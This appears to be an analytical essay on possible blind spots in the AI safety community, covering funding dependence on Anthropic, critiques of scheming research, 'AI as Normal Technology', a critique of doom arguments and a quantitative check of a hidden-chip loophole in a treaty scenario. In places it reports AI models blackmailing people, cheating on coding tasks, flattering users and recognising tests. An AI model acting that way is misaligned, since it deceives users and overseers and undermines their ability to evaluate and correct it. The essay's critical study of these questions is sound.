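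A belief in fast takeoff would excuse more, because a fast takeoff leaves no years of commercial products, public debate or legislation to prepare for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of work on public communication is worth 10 points if takeoff is gradual and nothing if it is fast, while a year of technical work is worth 1 point if takeoff is gradual and 3 if it is fast. Someone who gives fast takeoff an 80% chance should expect 2 points from communication and 2.6 from technical work, and so should choose technical work. The two are equal at 75%, and below that communication is the better choice, with 3 points against 2.4 at 70%.

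With these numbers, it was reasonable for someone confident in a fast takeoff to ignore the public, but a mistake for someone only slightly less sure. Even the confident person should have wanted a few people to prepare, because the first person to draft a policy proposal usually adds more than the fiftieth. Hanson, Christiano and Grace had all published reasons to doubt a fast takeoff, so the confidence itself came partly from discounting their arguments.

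Three of the seven misses were related. Commercial release, public concern and open government interest all require a long period in which AI is useful but not yet overwhelming, so people who gave that period little weight were likely to miss all three. The race between founders is different, because a fast takeoff makes a race more dangerous. Alexander used that argument against OpenAI in 2015, so people who shared his assumption of a fast takeoff could not use it as an excuse for joining the race.

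Hindsight bias affects any table that lists who foresaw what, since a search through enough old posts will find somebody who turned out to be right. Gloor suspected hindsight bias in his own case. One check is whether the early writer gave evidence that readers could have assessed at the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited software already in use, and Alexander described incentives that anyone could think through. Christiano's expectation about human values does worse on this check, because the evidence that he held it is largely his own memory.

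Later criticisms may also rely more on hindsight. Three months before the pause letter, Grace complained about the silence on slowing down AI, when she could not know how the public would respond. McLean's interviewees all spoke after ChatGPT's release, and some of the mistakes they named may have become obvious to them only then.

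## What the pattern suggests about blind spots today

The causes of the earlier misses suggest where to look for current ones: published ideas that few people act on because they discount them, subjects that people avoid because they are taboo, and opinions that people voice only after changing jobs because they fear for their reputations. At least five possible blind spots fit one of these descriptions. Critics have published a case for each, and each case has a serious reply, so it helps to decide now what evidence would show that the critics are right.

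### Dependence on Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put just over $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, it would be more than five times that amount.

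Researchers depend on the company too. In the comments on *Have we already lost?*, one reader suggested that only Anthropic and its close partners might still have much influence on events. Someone replied that this was false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. A commenter also pointed out that many worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, which makes them hard for outsiders to study without a company's help.

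*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the new donors will end up funding similar things without anyone planning it. They share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Reputational pressure could cause a blind spot here, because a group that hopes for their money has a reason to go easy on Anthropic.

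The best reply is that people are criticising Anthropic loudly. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement against the company, and in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) it condemned a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI", meaning AI that builds more powerful AI. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic told Nolan that it wants AI companies to compete on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, took a middle position, writing that a company can be the best alternative and still not be good enough. Governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have also begun to fund safety work.

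So there is no general taboo on criticising Anthropic. But Adler never depended on the company for his living, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who spoke at a protest on the day of the listing, had already resigned. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so pressure from this money has hardly begun. The worry will have been justified if groups that criticise Anthropic or campaign for a pause get almost none of the new money by the end of 2027, or if they tone down their criticism after applying for it.

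### Isolation from academic research

Academics mostly dismissed alignment as a fringe subject until recently, so the community built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Transformer's article links this separation to a complaint from academic language researchers. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, don't engage with existing research and "reinvent" known methods. This is a literal case of discounting, since the ideas are in print and people have not read them.

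A more serious warning concerns research on scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its overseers. One group of researchers compared this work to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when people who badly wanted a result read too much into the animals' behavior. They pointed out that most papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit group who already expect dangerous AI. These critics want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

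Defenders of the present system say academic review is too slow to be useful. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some now hand the job to ChatGPT. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models. These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they do not explain why outsiders could not check the results afterwards.

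Researchers could easily test whether the comparison with the ape studies is fair. They could give the transcripts behind a well-known finding to specialists in animal behaviour or linguistics, without saying which ones are supposed to show scheming. If the specialists repeatedly saw nothing unusual where the original team saw scheming, the comparison would be fair.

### A popular movement with other aims

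In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. On 10 April, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over two years in an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that many people outside the AI world were openly pleased about the attack, and some asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail.

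The public's complaints about AI are mostly about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In a 2025 poll, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Some opponents object on other grounds. For example, Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, urged educators not to accept AI as ordinary (Watters, 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*). By November, Tangermann (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress.

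Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the groups who take part will decide what goes into the law. He thinks the safety community avoids ordinary politics. If he is right, the cause is something close to a taboo, because members have long worried that talking about jobs or data centres would distract from the risk of extinction.

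Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes a good case for staying out of the movement. A movement that tries to satisfy everyone may drop the one concern that brought the safety community into politics, and the community could lose its reputation for expertise through a badly run campaign. But his argument is about whether the community should lead such a movement, and the movement is growing without it. On violence, Transformer's writer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if frightening messages reliably made people violent. This suggests that most listeners won't become violent, but a single attacker can badly damage a cause.

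The blind spot would be clear if Congress passed a major AI law that covered data centres and children but not the loss of control of AI. If officials acted against peaceful safety groups after a second attack, that would show the groups had not prepared for being blamed.

### A sharp fall in investment

Anthropic offered its shares at $83, and they briefly passed $111 on their first day. They were at $87.28 the next day amid a wider fall in technology stocks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and dropped below the offer price four days later. Reuters valued the company at about 40 times its previous year's sales and reported doubts about whether AI spending would pay off quickly enough.

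A deeper fall in share prices would hit the safety community and the AI companies together. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) had made this connection in September. At half the offer price, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion. One charity director told Pollard that effective altruists have learned from FTX not to rely on a single funder. But replacing one funder with ten who all hold Anthropic shares spreads out the funding decisions without reducing the financial risk.

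If a crash led companies to buy fewer chips, AI would probably advance more slowly, as many safety researchers want, and governments might have a few extra years to agree on rules. But the organisations that should be drafting those rules would be laying people off at the same time, and politicians might take the crash as proof that the whole subject had been hype. Most of the community's forecasts assume rapid growth in computing power, so this possibility gets little attention.

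The fall in share prices is not yet a good reason to worry. Prices are still close to what investors first agreed to pay, and Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that several analysts remained positive when the shares fell below $83. A fall in share prices also need not stop a technology. Internet use, for example, kept growing after internet stocks collapsed in 2000. Spending is therefore a better guide than share prices, and there will be reason to worry when large companies start to cancel data centres and donors postpone grants they have already promised.

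### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most serious possibility is that the community is wrong about the danger itself. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an alternative view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI important, but normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades.

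"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, a person or firm deciding to use a product, and that use spreading through society. Better methods can arrive suddenly, but the later stages depend on how fast people reorganise their work. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other areas where mistakes have serious consequences.

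Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help find out. They think it is like the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That estimate reflected imprecise measurements, and further observations settled whether it would hit. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now would reveal whether one will happen.

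"AI as Normal Technology" doubts the classic story of a machine that takes an order too literally. It argues that a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would switch it off long before anyone gave it real power. The paper treats deception by AI as an important engineering problem, and expects AI to help detect it. It would put most defences outside the model, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, while an email filter can still catch the fraud.

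If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, some of the community's proposals would do harm. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which they think is the more likely danger. Making powerful models widely available would spread power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain, so a compromise may not protect against either danger.

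The argument about the robot is weakest for a model that can tell when people are testing it. Claude Mythos 5's successors behaved much better than it did, as one would expect of an engineering problem, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. The argument about slow adoption also has a gap, because AI has spread very quickly within AI research. If AI speeds up the invention of better AI, slow adoption by hospitals offers less protection.

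oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a different objection. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. She thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

The two sides have moved close enough to test some of their differences. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expect AI to keep improving quickly and want early warning of AI that automates AI research. They asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, so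 the community can see whether the result changes.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Matthew Barnett had earlier argued with MIRI over what GPT-4 showed about human values. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a broader criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers no theory that evidence could refute. Barnett and his co-authors all work at Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the book is right.

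The book argues that training gives AIs strange motives that have little to do with what their makers wanted. Its online appendix cites real cases, including models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are familiar human failings, which better fit the theory that models pick up human motives from human writing. They accept that a friendly model could be hiding its true aims, but argue that taking this idea seriously requires specific evidence, just as it would to suspect that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone.

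They also reject the book's comparison of AI training with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who like ice cream. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

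Finally, Barnett and colleagues dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that engineers must get alignment right before AI is strong enough to take over the world, because they can't correct it afterwards. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs are like Microsoft, which is hard for anyone to shut down but can't take over the world. During that period, people could find faults and fix them.

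People who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum defended reasoning without direct evidence. They argued that a model too weak to plan a long deception will not show one, so the absence of such deception today proves little. They added that when researchers produce an example in an experiment, sceptics call it artificial. Another reader thought the argument over alien motives was a distraction, since one selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous enough.

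In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on insecure code made a model behave badly in general, which is evidence against the claim that you get what you train for. But nobody had derived that result from the older theory. Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory should predict what present models will do, and the book would be more persuasive if it made such predictions.

Evidence that the community is wrong about the danger would take years to build up. The evidence would be that models gained abilities and permissions while serious misbehaviour became rarer, even in tests they could not recognise as tests, and that AI agents kept failing at open-ended research. If agents stopped failing and AI research then sped up abruptly, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

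### Writing a scenario in detail

Writers of a detailed scenario have to say what happens next, which exposes assumptions that can go unnoticed in a general argument. Daniel Kokotajlo has been writing such scenarios the longest. In August 2021 he described the world up to 2026, and the interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". This is one writer's record, though, and people examined it closely because he had become famous.

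The AI Futures Project calls his group's newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in the late 2020s in which the US and China agree to trace the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The two countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities step by step, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

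The plan fills a gap that hurt the community in 2023, when it had public attention but few proposals. It is also specific enough to criticize. One commenter wants to ban researchers from sharing new ideas about AI. Others prefer to restrict chips more tightly or to stop for more than 25 years, an option the scenario includes as "Plan S". Kokotajlo's group says Plan S might even be better.

### Checking Plan A

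Gloor's check for incongruence starts from a single change, which in Plan A is the limit on AI. The limit protects people only if nobody can build something more dangerous in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a government hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Suppose the world's chips at the time of the deal total 100 units, and a dangerous AI would need all 100 with the methods known then (an invented figure). The hidden project has 1.5 units, so methods must become about 67 times (100/1.5) as efficient before the project succeeds, which takes about six doublings.

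| Time for methods to double in efficiency | Time until 1.5 units are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 years | About 12 years |
| 1 year | About 6 years |
| 6 months | About 3 years |

With these numbers, the project has to wait more than a decade only if each doubling takes at least 20 months. The scenario's huge workforce of expert-level AIs could shorten that time. Some of what they learn about making AI trustworthy could also make it cheaper to build, and because the plan keeps AI research public, people on a secret project could read it. The plan does include measures to slow progress in methods. Keeping the research secret would not obviously work better. One commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without telling the other.

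The scenario relies on more chips for much of its progress. Every citizen receives a dividend linked to computing power, and the dividend grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If it rises in proportion to computing power, then computing power has grown 64-fold, from at least 100 units to 6,400. If one in every thousand new chips went missing, a secret project would gain 6.3 units, about four times the 1.5 units it hid at the start. To keep the new losses below 1.5 units, inspectors could lose track of no more than about one new chip in 4,200.

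Voters would respond too. People whose income rises with computing power have a strong reason to want more of it, and the deal has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. The writers deliberately assume that America makes only good choices, and they hope that trusted AI forecasters will help voters see the long-term risks. But the president has to sign the deal in the late 2020s, before those forecasters have earned much trust.

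The plan is still possible, and it had already identified the risk from hidden chips. The check shows that the plan depends on how fast methods improve and how many chips inspectors lose track of. Researchers can start measuring both now, years before any treaty.

### Recording predictions and paying for dissent

Recording predictions about such measurements would prevent arguments like the one over what MIRI had expected of language models. A useful prediction includes an event, a date and a probability, for example a 60% chance that Anthropic's staff or founders will give at least $1 million to one of the company's public critics by the end of 2027. People who disagree should each give a number. If someone who is worried about dependence on Anthropic and someone who is not both say 60%, the outcome will not show which of them is right, and they need a different question.

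Predictions only cover questions that somebody thought to ask, so the community also needs people who disagree with it. At present it mostly notices those who leave. Coxon made headlines around the world by resigning, while somebody who argues quietly inside a company may suffer for it and get no credit. Before approving its largest grant, a funder could pay a critic to write the best case against it, publish the result, and promise to renew the critic's contract whatever the conclusion. Coefficient Giving already does something close to this as the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism of the field's shared funders. No trial has shown that paying for dissent improves decisions, and it could encourage people to disagree because they are paid to. Asking critics to record predictions too would make it easier to tell which of them to listen to.

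Every blind spot described here comes from something a critic has published, so somebody has already partly seen it. All these methods would miss a possibility that nobody has described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, gave a recent example on 3 December, when the American government and several large technology companies were urging everyone to adopt new encryption quickly after sudden advances in code-breaking. He warned that AI would gain abilities that people "were not considering in advance". Organisations can prepare for such abilities only in general ways, such as keeping some money uncommitted and some staff free to change projects.
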